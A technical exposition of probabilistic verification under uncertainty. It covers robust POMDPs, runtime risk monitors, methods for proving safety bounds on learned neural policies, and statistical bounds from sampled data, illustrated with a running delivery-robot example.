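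The components in this model all move at once. If they take turns instead, something has to decide which one goes next, and that decision can leak a secret, as it does with the cryptographers. *Switched Probabilistic I/O Automata* (Cheung, Lynch and colleagues, 2005) avoids this by making the components hand over control explicitly, so that at most one is active at a time. *Switched PIOA*, another paper on the framework, describes the mechanism as a single token that the components pass around, and only the component holding it makes scheduling decisions.

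Lynch, Segala and their collaborators also developed a model that groups each component's actions into "tasks" and fixes the order of the tasks in advance, so the order can't depend on a secret. A second scheduler, which sees only what the components communicate, settles the remaining choices. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on Nancy Lynch's work, traces this model to a difficulty with combining automata that make both random and non-deterministic choices.

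Two components can behave identically alone but differently inside a larger system. Suppose a signal triggers the toss of a hidden coin. One guesser writes down an answer just before the signal, and another just after it. On their own, the two guessers can produce the same answers with the same probabilities. When the coin is added, an all-seeing scheduler can make the late guesser right every time but the early one only half the time. An engineer who has verified a system with the early guesser therefore needs a new proof before swapping in the late one. If the scheduler can't see the coin, both guessers are right half the time, and the swap is harmless. Cheung and colleagues prove that their model is compositional, so replacing a component with an equivalent one doesn't change the behaviour of the whole.

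Verification becomes much harder when the scheduler can't see the whole state. Nature is then in the same position as the agent in a POMDP, and the same undecidability arises. Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a set of states under distributed schedulers, or even approximate it to within a given error.

Their proof uses the machines from the earlier undecidability result, which read a string of letters and change state at random. They split such a machine into two components, one that holds the machine's state and one that picks the next letter without access to that state. A deterministic scheduler for the second component is then a string of letters, so finding the worst scheduler means finding the string that the machine is most likely to accept. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do this, even if it only has to distinguish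 machines that accept some string almost certainly from machines that accept every string with a probability near zero. Giro and D'Argenio also prove that random schedulers do no better than deterministic ones. Their result applies to the token-based model too, because the component that picks the letters can keep the token.

The ordinary calculation is still useful because the schedulers it considers include every distributed one. If the highest risk under all-seeing schedulers is below the limit, the guarantee also holds for distributed schedulers. If it is above the limit, the guarantee may or may not hold for them. *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* (Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti, 2014) describes a method that narrows the gap between the highest risks for all-seeing and distributed schedulers by refining the model in response to counterexamples and running an ordinary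 model checker again.

For a safety claim, it seems best to try the all-seeing scheduler first and restrict what it sees only if the bound is too high. A guarantee that depends on hiding the coin's outcome from the environment fails if the environment's behavior can depend on that outcome after all.

### The robot's sensor when *q* is unknown

The delivery robot takes the long route after an alarm from its sensor and the short route otherwise. Its risk is 0.14 if a pedestrian is present and 0.06 if not, so for a pedestrian probability of *q* it is

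0.14*q* + 0.06(1 − *q*) = 0.06 + 0.08*q*.

This meets the operator's limit of 0.1 only up to *q* = 0.5, and reaches 0.14 if the pedestrian is always there. Because the risk rises with *q*, an upper bound on *q* is all the engineer needs to find the worst case:

| Upper bound on *q* | Always short | Obey the sensor | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.1 |
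| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 (no information) | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

The sensor raises the highest acceptable bound from 0.2 to 0.5, so the engineer can know much less about pedestrians and still let the robot use the short route. But with no information about *q*, only the long route is safe enough. Any policy that sometimes takes the short route will sometimes do so with a pedestrian on it, so its risk is above 0.1 if a pedestrian is always present.

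These figures also assume that the sensor's error rates are right. If fog raised the rate of missed pedestrians from 0.2 to 0.5, the risk with a pedestrian present would rise from 0.14 to 0.2. The overall risk at *q* = 0.3 would then be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.102, just over the limit.

### Robust POMDPs

A robust POMDP is a POMDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in an uncertainty set. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition that allows nature's view to be limited too. The agent and nature each receive private observations, and both receive public ones. Nature remembers its own choices and the agent's past actions, but the agent never sees nature's choices directly. Sensor error rates can also be uncertain, because including the latest observation in the state turns uncertain observation probabilities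 into uncertain transition probabilities.

The definition has two more parts, which Bovy and colleagues call stickiness and order of play. Stickiness determines when nature's choices become fixed. For each unknown probability, a function of nature's current observations and the agent's action determines whether the value nature has just chosen must stay the same from then on. Under full stickiness, nature's first choice fixes everything, while under zero stickiness nature can always choose again. These extremes correspond to static and dynamic uncertainty in robust MDPs.

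Bovy and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that may drift off course. If a dented blade causes the drift, the probability of drifting is unknown but fixed, which calls for full stickiness. If the wind causes it, the probability changes over time, which calls for zero stickiness. In one intermediate case, a city tries out different positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones before making the positions permanent, so the probability of detection can change at first but eventually becomes fixed.

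If the drone has a dented blade, it can learn its drift from experience, because an estimate from the first ten minutes still applies in the next ten. Under zero stickiness, past drift doesn't help predict future drift, beyond the fact that both lie within the same set.

### Why stickiness changes the result

In a robust MDP whose uncertainty set is (*s*, *a*)-rectangular, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case value, because the agent needs no memory and nature then gains nothing by changing its choice. This argument fails for POMDPs, where the agent generally needs memory. Bovy and colleagues prove that static and dynamic uncertainty can then give different values, even when the uncertainty set is (*s*, *a*)-rectangular.

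Their example amounts to a guessing game. Each run falls into group 1 or group 2 with probability 0.5, and both players can see which. The agent then picks action *a* or *b*, and the reward depends on a hidden draw:

- In group 2, *b* earns 200 with probability *q*, and otherwise *a* earns 100. The wrong action earns nothing.
- In group 1, a tenth of the runs follow the same rule. In the rest, *a* earns 200 with probability *p*, and otherwise *b* earns 100. The agent can't tell these runs apart.

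Nature picks *p* and *q*, and *q* must be at least 0.1. In group 1, the agent's best policy is to choose *a* with probability 1/3. The average reward is then 63⅓ + 10*q*, regardless of *p*, so a smaller *q* is better for nature.

Under full stickiness, the same *q* applies in both groups. The agent can exploit this by choosing *a* with probability 0.7 in group 2, which gives an average of 70 − 10*q* there. Any reduction in *q* that hurts the agent in group 1 now helps it equally in group 2. The overall average is

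0.5(63⅓ + 10*q*) + 0.5(70 − 10*q*) = 66⅔,

whatever nature picks.

Under zero stickiness, nature can choose *q* after seeing the group, picking a low value in group 1 and a high one in group 2. The agent then does best by guarding against the worst *q* in each group separately. In group 2 it chooses *a* with probability 2/3, which yields 66⅔ for every *q*. In group 1 nature picks *q* = 0.1, which leaves the agent with 64⅓. The overall average is 65½.

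The difference is less than 2%, but the example shows that an algorithm for one assumption can give the wrong value for the other. Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier solution methods and find that four assume zero stickiness and two assume full stickiness. One of the four comes from a paper that describes its problem as having a single fixed model but solves the version in which nature can keep changing the model. This errs on the side of caution. The opposite mistake, such as using a method for a dented blade on a drone in changing wind, would be more dangerous.

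### Who moves first

The order of play determines whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing. As in robust MDPs, this can greatly change the result. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent can guarantee an average reward of 150 if nature moves first, but only 30 if the agent moves first.

For the delivery robot, the worst-case risk of 0.14 assumes that the pedestrian is already there when the sensor takes its reading. Suppose instead that the path is empty during the reading and that the pedestrian steps onto it once the robot has set off. The sensor gives a false alarm with probability 0.2, which sends the robot the long way. Otherwise the robot takes the short route and meets the pedestrian. Its risk is

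0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26.

The sensor works as specified in both cases, so an engineer who wants to rely on the figure of 0.14 has to show that pedestrians don't arrive after the reading.

### The game behind a robust POMDP

Bovy and colleagues translate a robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, in which both players may have limited sight. When the agent moves first, each round goes as follows:

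1. The game is in a state that combines the original state with a record of every probability that nature has fixed so far.
2. The agent picks an action on the basis of its own observations, and the game moves to a state that belongs to nature.
3. Nature sees the action and picks values for the unknown probabilities, which must agree with the record.
4. Chance draws the next state from the resulting distribution, and the record gains any value that has just become fixed.

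For the drone with the dented blade, the record contains the drift probability from the first round onwards. The drone can't observe the record, so it has to infer the drift from its location estimates. With wind, the record stays empty and the game has a finite number of states. Under full stickiness, the game has infinitely many states, because there are infinitely many possible drift probabilities and each leads to separate states.

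Every policy in the robust POMDP corresponds to one in the game with the same value, so results about such games carry over. Bovy and colleagues prove that, for a limited number of steps, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by deviating alone. So there is a best value the agent can guarantee and a policy that achieves it. They leave open whether the same is true for discounted rewards over unlimited time. The proof doesn't provide a practical algorithm, and they leave adapting existing game solvers to future work.

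### When there are only a few possible environments

Multi-environment MDPs, in which the true environment is one of a short list, are a simpler case of full stickiness. Adding the true environment's index to the state and hiding only that index from the agent turns such a model into a POMDP. Chance picks the index at the start if the list comes with a prior, and nature picks it otherwise.

Whether a policy succeeds with probability 1 does not depend on the prior, as long as the prior gives every environment some weight. The overall probability of success is a weighted average of the probabilities in the separate environments, so it equals 1 only if all of them do. A threshold guarantee does depend on the prior. Suppose the robot faces one of two streets, and a pedestrian is always present on the first and never on the second. With equal weights, the policy that follows the sensor has an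 average risk of (0.14 + 0.06)/2 = 0.1, which meets the limit, but its risk on the first street is 0.14.

These models are easier to analyse than general POMDPs because the hidden number never changes. Once an observation rules out an environment, that environment stays ruled out. If two environments differ only in their probabilities, and the agent can keep repeating a step where they differ, it can become as confident as it likes about which is the true one. If it never reaches such a step, it doesn't need to tell them apart.

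Raskin and Sankur introduced multi-environment MDPs in 2014 and showed that several problems undecidable for POMDPs are decidable for these models. Later work with Chatterjee and Doyen extended this to a broad class of specifications about infinite behaviour. An algorithm can decide whether the agent can reach a good region and stay there forever with probability 1 in every environment, and whether the agent can bring its worst-case probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. An algorithm can also approximate the best worst-case probability, although the known method may need doubly exponential memory.

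### Estimating risk while the system runs

A policy's risk is an average over everything the sensor might report. Once the system is running, an operator may also want to know the risk given the readings so far. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a plane about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The plane's perception system reports the vehicle's position with known error rates, but there is no precise data on how the vehicle moves, so the model treats its movements as non-deterministic. After each reading, a monitor has to determine whether landing is too dangerous.

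Let *r*(*s*) be the risk in state *s*, for instance the probability of a crash within the next ten steps. If we fix nature's policy σ, the risk after a sequence of readings τ is the average of *r*(*s*) over the possible current states, weighted by their probabilities given τ. The monitor reports the highest value that any σ can produce:

*R*(τ) = max over σ of Σₛ Pr(*s* | τ, σ) × *r*(*s*).

Nature sees the full state here, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

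Suppose *q* lies between 0.05 and 0.3 for the delivery robot. If the sensor is silent, the belief that a pedestrian is present is at most 0.06/0.62 = 0.097, so the short route's risk is at most 0.074 and the monitor can allow it. After an alarm, the belief can be as high as 0.24/0.38 = 0.63, so the risk can reach 0.208. If *q* is completely unknown, the monitor has to report a risk of 0.3 for the short route even after silence, because a pedestrian may always be there and the sensor may have missed them. The policy's overall risk in that case is only 0.14, since most pedestrians set off the alarm.

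A monitor can keep a list of the states consistent with the readings if a system has only non-determinism, or update a single belief if it has only chance. With both, each choice by nature may lead to a different belief, so the monitor has to track a set of them. It can ignore any belief that is a mixture of others, because the highest risk always occurs at a corner of the set. Even so, Junges and colleagues construct models with 2*n* + 1 states in which the set has 2^*n* corners, which is more than a billion for a model with 61 states.

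The monitor can't safely discard unlikely states to save memory. In one example, a belief assigns probability 1/4 to one state, and only that state can lead to the next reading. A monitor that had rounded the 1/4 down to zero would treat the reading as impossible and could underestimate the risk by any amount.

Junges and colleagues avoid tracking beliefs by building a new MDP from the readings:

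1. Make a separate copy of the states for each time step, so that a state and its copy number show how many readings have arrived.
2. Send every path that contradicts a reading back to the start.
3. From each state *s* in the last copy, move to "bad" with probability *r*(*s*), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise to "good".
4. Compute the highest probability of reaching "bad".

Restarting the contradictory paths has the same effect as running many simulations and keeping only those that match the readings, so the result is the risk given those readings. The computation takes polynomial time because its last step is an ordinary reachability problem, but the MDP grows with every reading.

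Junges and colleagues tested both methods on simulated runs of up to 500 readings, with a limit of one second per reading. On a version of the airport problem with 20,232 states and a more complicated sensor, belief tracking failed on all 50 runs and the new method succeeded on all 50. The number of states predicted difficulty poorly. Belief tracking succeeded on all 50 runs of a robot navigation problem with 377,101 states, but on only one run of another navigation problem with 2,161 states. In the smaller problem, the robot could see the other robot only at close range, and many positions fitted the same readings.

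## Which safety statements can be proved about a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network that maps what the agent sees to an action, or to a probability for each action. Once training stops, the network is a fixed policy, and an engineer with a model of the environment can try to prove that the policy is safe in that model. Assuming the model is correct, the strength of the safety statement depends on which parts of the model have probabilities.

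### Five safety statements

Let *B* be the set of bad states. With the policy fixed, an engineer might want to prove that:

1. the agent never reaches *B*, however chance and nature turn out;
2. the agent reaches *B* with probability 0, whatever nature does;
3. the agent reaches *B* with probability at most *p*, whatever nature does;
4. the agent reaches *B* with probability at most *p*, given probabilities for everything outside the agent;
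5. the expected cost of a run is at most *c*.

Each of the first three implies the next. The fifth doesn't follow from the others, because a run that avoids *B* can still have a high cost. "Never" and "with probability 0" mean the same in a finite model, because any path to a bad state has positive probability if nature makes the choices that lead along it. They can differ when states are continuous. For example, a robot moved by continuous noise could land on one exact point, but with probability 0.

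A bound on expected cost limits only the average, so some runs can still be very bad. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a robot that enters a hazard at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps. If the expected cost is at most *c*, the probability of a cost of *k* or more is at most *c*/*k*, so the robot enters the hazard ten or more times with a probability of at most 0.15. To limit the probability of even one entry to 0.1 in this way, the engineer would have to prove an average of at most 0.1 entries.

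| Statement | Models that can express it | What to compute for a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | All, including transition systems | Whether any path leads to *B* |
| Probability 0 | All models with chance | In finite models, the same |
| At most *p*, whatever nature does | MDPs in which nature picks the actions, set-valued transitions, robust MDPs, stochastic games | The highest risk over nature's policies |
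| At most *p* | Markov chains, MDPs, POMDPs | The risk of one Markov chain |
| Expected cost at most *c* | All models with chance, plus a cost for each step | The expected cost, or the highest one if nature has choices |

If costs add up until the agent reaches a goal, the program must first check that the agent reaches it with probability 1. Otherwise the cost may grow forever.

Most tools for neural networks prove something weaker than any of these. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The tool proves that the network won't choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a given distance of the expected one. The proof needs no model of the environment, but it covers only one decision. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can pass such a check at every step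 and still lead to an accident, because small errors add up over a long run. They also report that there are no standard benchmarks yet for verifying whole runs.

### What remains once the policy is fixed

If everything outside the agent has a probability, fixing the policy produces a Markov chain. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes a language model as the policy and checks the resulting chain with the model checker Storm.

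*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), which tests policies written by language models, describes how the tool COOL-MC builds the chain. Starting from the initial state, the tool looks up the policy's action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. This can save a lot of work. If every state offers four actions with two outcomes each, there are about a billion possible ten-step paths, but a deterministic policy leaves only 1,024. The paper then compares each policy's result with the best that any policy could achieve in the full MDP.

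If nature has choices, fixing the policy leaves an MDP in which nature picks every action. A threshold guarantee must then hold for all of nature's policies, so the program computes the highest risk any of them produces. For the delivery robot that obeys its sensor, this is 0.14, so the engineer can't prove that the risk stays within the operator's limit of 0.1. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows that Storm can do such calculations for interval MDPs too.

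### Policies with memory

Checking a given finite-memory policy for a POMDP is easy, even though finding the best policy is undecidable. A POMDP with *n* states and a policy with *m* memory states form a Markov chain with at most *nm* states, so checking the policy means solving at most *nm* linear equations. The five-loop model described earlier has 30 states and needs an agent with 2,310 memory states, which gives at most 69,300 equations, and a computer can solve these quickly.

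There is no general limit on how much memory a good policy may need, which is a problem when searching for a policy but not when an engineer already has one.

A recurrent neural network's memory is a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. This memory is technically finite, but twelve 32-bit numbers can take more than 10¹¹⁵ combinations of values. The program needs to consider only the combinations that can arise, but their number also grows quickly. With two possible observations there are about a million sequences of 20 observations, and with ten there are 10²⁰.

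In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) therefore estimate a simpler quantity. They fix a situation, such as a robot next to an obstacle, and estimate the share of memory states possible in that situation that lead the network to choose an undesired action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

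Their method, RNN-ProVe, records the network's memory states during training and trains a classifier to recognise which ones can arise in a given situation. It then samples memory states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how often the network makes the wrong choice in the rest. They tested it on robots that navigate grids with obstacles:

| Grid | Exact method | RNN-ProVe | Sampling without the classifier |
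|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.43% (216 seconds) | 1.42% (0.03 seconds) | 23.87% |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% (1,051 seconds) | 13.37% (0.02 seconds) | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | No result in 45 minutes | 0.79% (0.02 seconds) | 4.94% |

The exact method in the table uses the same classifier. Sampling without the classifier gives figures that are far too high, because most random memory states could never arise.

These percentages count every memory state equally, however rarely it arises, so 13% doesn't mean that the robot crashes in 13% of runs. They are also statistical estimates. On the largest grid the margin of error is 2.61 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 3.4%.

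### Bounding a neural policy region by region

COOL-MC's method fails when the state is continuous, since there are infinitely many positions and speeds to ask the policy about. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by grouping states into regions. Their method applies to policies that choose actions at random, and limits the risk over a fixed number of steps:

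1. Cover the possible starting states with regions, such as rectangles or octagons.
2. For each region, compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the policy picks each action.
3. If the bounds are too far apart, split the region and compute them again.
4. For each region and action, compute a new region that contains every state the action could lead to. Return to step 2 until the step limit.
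5. Combine the regions and bounds into an interval MDP, and compute the highest probability of reaching a bad region.

The second step uses the fact that each hidden unit in the network either passes on its input or outputs zero. A yes-or-no variable can represent which of the two happens, so mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method, can find the highest and lowest score that each action can get anywhere in the region. The network turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose "brake" scores between 0 and 1 and "accelerate" between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is highest when the scores are 1 and 0, which gives 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.73. It is lowest when the scores are 0 and 0.5, which gives 1/(1 + 1.65) = 0.38.

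The real system in these tests contains no non-determinism, since the policy's probabilities are exact and each action has a single certain result. Non-determinism appears only because the model no longer records where in a region the agent is. The proof allows for any position in the region and any action probabilities within the bounds. The system's real behavior is one of these possibilities, so the highest risk in the interval MDP can't be lower than the true risk.

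The risk in the model can be much higher than the real risk, because nature can make choices in the model that never occur in reality. Suppose a car crosses two regions and crashes if it fails to brake in either. The policy brakes with probability 0.8 in one half of each region and 0.95 in the other. If every real car passes through one worse half and one better half, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24. In the model, nature can put the car in the worse half both times, which raises the risk to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

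Bacci and Parker tested the method on a cruise-control policy that must not run into the car in front within seven steps. The results below are all for this task. The threshold is the widest gap between bounds that the program accepts without splitting the region. Merging saves time by reusing an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it.

| Regions | Threshold | Merging | Upper bound on risk | Minutes |
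|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |

The true risk is at most 0.031, but an operator with a limit of 0.1 would have rejected the policy after either of the first two calculations. A high bound therefore doesn't show that a policy is dangerous. In another test, an agent had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. The calculation with rectangles gave a bound of 0.63, while the one with octagons took about the same time and gave a proof that the risk was 0.

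The method is slow. The networks had only two hidden layers of at most 64 units each, and the step limits were typically the longest the program could handle in three hours. Using smaller regions usually tightens the bound, but the bound may not converge to the true risk. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) studies when it does. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to analyze because they contain operations that the usual methods for simple hidden units don't cover. Marzari and colleagues list them as an open problem.

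### Policies that rely on a camera

Many robots use one network to interpret camera images and a separate component to choose actions. The engineer must then account for perception errors, which depend on lighting, weather and other conditions that are hard to express as equations.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) put intervals on the perception errors instead of the policy's choices. In their main test, a simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes when YOLO11, an object detector, recognises it. They used 181,000 data points to estimate the probability of detection at each distance, with the distances grouped into bins.

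Grouping distances into bins causes the same problem here as grouping does for a policy. In a test with an artificial detector, the probability of detection falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. A model that uses 0.5 for the whole bin overstates the probability at 40 metres. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the data and widen each bin's probability interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. They also add a margin for sampling error.

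To check their bounds, they ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second. The car crashed 330 times, a risk of about 0.66. Their model's range contained the measured risk for every bin width, while the range from an earlier method that uses a single probability per bin never contained it. The proof assumes that the fitted curve doesn't underestimate the change within a bin. The model also draws a new detection result at each step, so it could underestimate the risk if a detector that misses an obstacle in one image is likely to miss it in the next.

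*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and a trained policy decides which way to push. The model divides positions into cells 0.05 wide. A car between −0.30 and −0.25 that moves about 0.06 in one step ends up between about −0.24 and −0.19, a range that overlaps two cells. The model lets an adversary choose which of the two the car enters.

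To find the cells a car can reach, their algorithm tries the policy only at the corners of each cell. If the network outputs a different action in the middle, the algorithm misses it. Bacci and Parker's optimisation avoids this by covering the whole region. Both camera studies also take their intervals from data, so their guarantees hold only with a stated statistical confidence.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats perception as pure chance, with a separate set of error probabilities for each environment condition. This gives a Markov chain and a single risk value for each condition. A single value is easier to interpret than a range, but it has no margin for errors in the estimated probabilities.

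Some camera systems can be proved never to reach a bad state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) presents a method for computing a set that contains every state the system can reach when the images are subject to geometric disturbances. If the set contains no bad state, the system never reaches one under the disturbances in the model.

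### Certificates

A certificate, which is a function *W* that assigns a number to each state, can prove a threshold guarantee for continuous states without an interval MDP. If *W* is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, is at least 10 in every bad state, and on average never rises from one step to the next, then the risk is at most 0.1. If the risk were higher, the runs that reach a bad state would be enough to bring the average of *W* above 1, which is impossible because the average starts at or below 1 and never rises. If nature also makes choices, the average must not rise under any of them.

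Such a function is hard to find by hand when the policy is a neural network. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the current approach, which trains a second network to serve as the certificate. A program looks for states that break the conditions, and training continues until there are none.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. Many learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. Suppose an agent stays at a goal once it arrives and earns 1 per step there, with each later step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. The goal then has a value of 10, and states from which the agent is certain to reach it in one or two steps have values of 9 and 8.1. Subtracting these values from 10 gives *W* = 0, 1 and 1.9.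 If *W* can't go below 0 and falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every step before the goal, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1.

By the theorem, a suitable value function is a certificate if the policy meets its specification with probability 1 and some further conditions hold. An engineer who doesn't yet know whether the policy meets the specification still has to check *W* in every state. The theory covers continuous states, but Abate and colleagues tested it only on a small grid, where they could calculate the value function exactly instead of learning it.

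### Two modelling errors

All these proofs rely on the model representing chance and non-determinism correctly. Suppose nobody knows how often pedestrians use the delivery robot's short route. The table shows the highest risk under the correct model and two incorrect ones.

| Model | Always short | Obey the sensor | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature places the pedestrian, chance decides the rest | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
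| A fair coin places the pedestrian | 0.175 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nature decides everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the engineer assumes that a pedestrian is present with probability 0.5, the sensor policy's risk is exactly 0.1, the operator's limit, so the engineer certifies it. But if a pedestrian is always present, the true risk is 0.14.

As with noDice, a fair coin can greatly understate the worst case. If an accident requires pedestrians to step out at ten crossings in a row, its probability is 1/1,024 with fair coins but 1 in the worst case. This mistake is easy to make with a learned policy, because a simulator has to place the pedestrians somehow and often does so at random. In a simulator that uses a fair coin, obeying the sensor looks exactly as safe as always taking the long route.

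The opposite error is to treat all chance as non-determinism. Whether the robot collides is then non-deterministic, as is the pedestrian's position. A collision is possible on both routes, so the highest risk is 1 on both, and the engineer has to forbid the trip. This error is harmless if the specification requires a risk of exactly zero, because whether the risk is zero depends only on which paths are possible. For any limit between 0 and 1, it rules out every policy that could fail.

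### When does "possible" mean "eventually happens"?

Treating chance as non-determinism also makes it hard to prove that an agent ever finishes its task. Suppose a robot can keep trying to pick up a parcel, but its gripper may fail on any attempt. Planning researchers call a plan strong if it is certain to reach the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions. The robot has no strong plan, because the model allows the gripper to fail every time.

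A strong cyclic plan only has to ensure that, from every state it may lead to, some sequence of outcomes completes the task. "Try until the parcel is up" is an example. To conclude that such a plan succeeds, we need a fairness assumption, which says that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome happens infinitely often.

In a finite MDP, the fairness assumption holds with probability 1, just as a coin tossed forever eventually lands heads. A strong cyclic plan therefore reaches the goal with probability 1. Fairness lets a planner use the fact that an outcome is random without knowing its probability.

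The assumption is unjustified if a hidden fact determines the outcome. If the parcel is bolted to the floor, every attempt fails, and the model lists success as possible only because the engineer didn't know about the bolts. A deterministic learned policy without memory can easily get stuck this way, because it sees the same image after each failure and repeats the same action. The assumption is also unjustified if somebody controls the outcome, for example by repeatedly taking the parcel out of the gripper.

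Even real chance may not be enough if the probabilities change. Suppose the gripper wears out, so that it succeeds with probability 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. Success remains possible at every attempt, but the probability that the robot never succeeds is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2.

An interval MDP rules this out if its lower bound on the probability of success is above zero. With a lower bound of 0.05, the probability of 100 failures in a row is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. An engineer can also use the bound to work out how long the robot may take, which is not possible with a fairness assumption alone.

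Fairness applies to accidents as well as successes. If a collision is possible on every trip and the robot makes trips forever, a collision eventually happens. If trips are independent and the collision probability on each is 0.1, the operator's limit, the robot has a 90% chance of at least one collision within 22 trips.

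## What can be guaranteed when the probabilities are estimated from data?

Most of the calculations so far took the model's probabilities as given. An engineer usually has to estimate them by running the robot or a simulator many times, and the estimates will be slightly wrong. Statistical methods can bound the error, but there is a small chance that the bound is wrong, and the methods work only for events that have a fixed probability.

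### From counts to a bound

Suppose the engineer doesn't know that the short route has a collision probability of 0.05 when no pedestrian is there. To estimate it, the engineer sends the robot down the empty route *n* times and counts the collisions. If the runs are independent and the true probability *p* is the same in each, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed frequency *f* is likely to be from *p*. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use it in a form equivalent to

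Pr(|*f* − *p*| > ε) ≤ 2*e*^(−2ε²*n*).

For 99% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.01 and solve for the margin of error, which gives ε = √(ln 200 / (2*n*)).

| Runs | Collisions | Observed frequency | Margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.076 |

After 1,000 runs the upper bound is just over the operator's limit of 0.1, so the engineer can't certify the route, even though the observed frequency is half the limit. After 4,000 runs the upper bound is 0.076, and the engineer can certify it.

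The first result narrowly fails, and a tighter bound would reverse it. An engineer who needs only an upper bound can use a one-sided version of the inequality, which gives 0.098. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) lists as an exact alternative, uses the binomial distribution and gives about 0.07.

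The number of runs needed depends mostly on how far the observed frequency is below the limit. With Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer needs 1,060 runs to show that a route meets the limit if the observed frequency is 0.05, and about 26,500 if it is 0.09. The long route's true risk is exactly 0.1, so it meets the limit, but the engineer will almost never be able to show this from data, because a valid 99% upper bound falls below the true value at most 1% of the time, however many runs there are.

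### Many estimates at once

Statistical model checking means estimating a probability from sampled runs to verify a system. It is simplest for a Markov chain, such as the one that results from fixing the policy when everything else is random. The engineer can simulate whole trips and count the collisions.

If the model still contains choices, there is no single frequency to count. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that some programs make the choices at random and others test a sample of policies. Both methods give only a lower bound on the highest probability, while a safety claim needs an upper bound.

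The usual method therefore estimates each transition separately. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as three steps, which a program repeats until the answer is precise enough:

1. Sample: run the system and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Infer: put a confidence interval around each frequency, which gives an interval MDP.
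3. Solve: compute the best and worst values of the interval MDP by robust value iteration.

The result is reliable only if every interval contains the true probability it estimates. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances of being wrong, a rule known as the union bound. An engineer who wants 99% confidence overall can therefore divide the permitted 1% chance of error equally among the intervals.

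Suppose the robot always takes the short route, and the engineer estimates three probabilities from 4,000 observations each. If each estimate is allowed a 0.33% chance of missing the true probability by more than the margin, the margin is 0.028.

| Quantity | Observed frequency | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 0.1 | 0.128 |
| Collision with a pedestrian present | 0.3 | 0.328 |
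| Collision with no pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.078 |

In the worst case all three are at their upper bounds, and the risk of a trip is

0.128 × 0.328 + 0.872 × 0.078 = 0.110.

The route fails even though its true risk is 0.075. Suilen and colleagues warn that estimation errors can accumulate along a path in this way. The route would pass with about 8,000 observations of each quantity, or 24,000 in total. Counting collisions over whole trips would need only about 4,240 trips, but the result would cover just one policy. The engineer can reuse the three intervals to check other policies.

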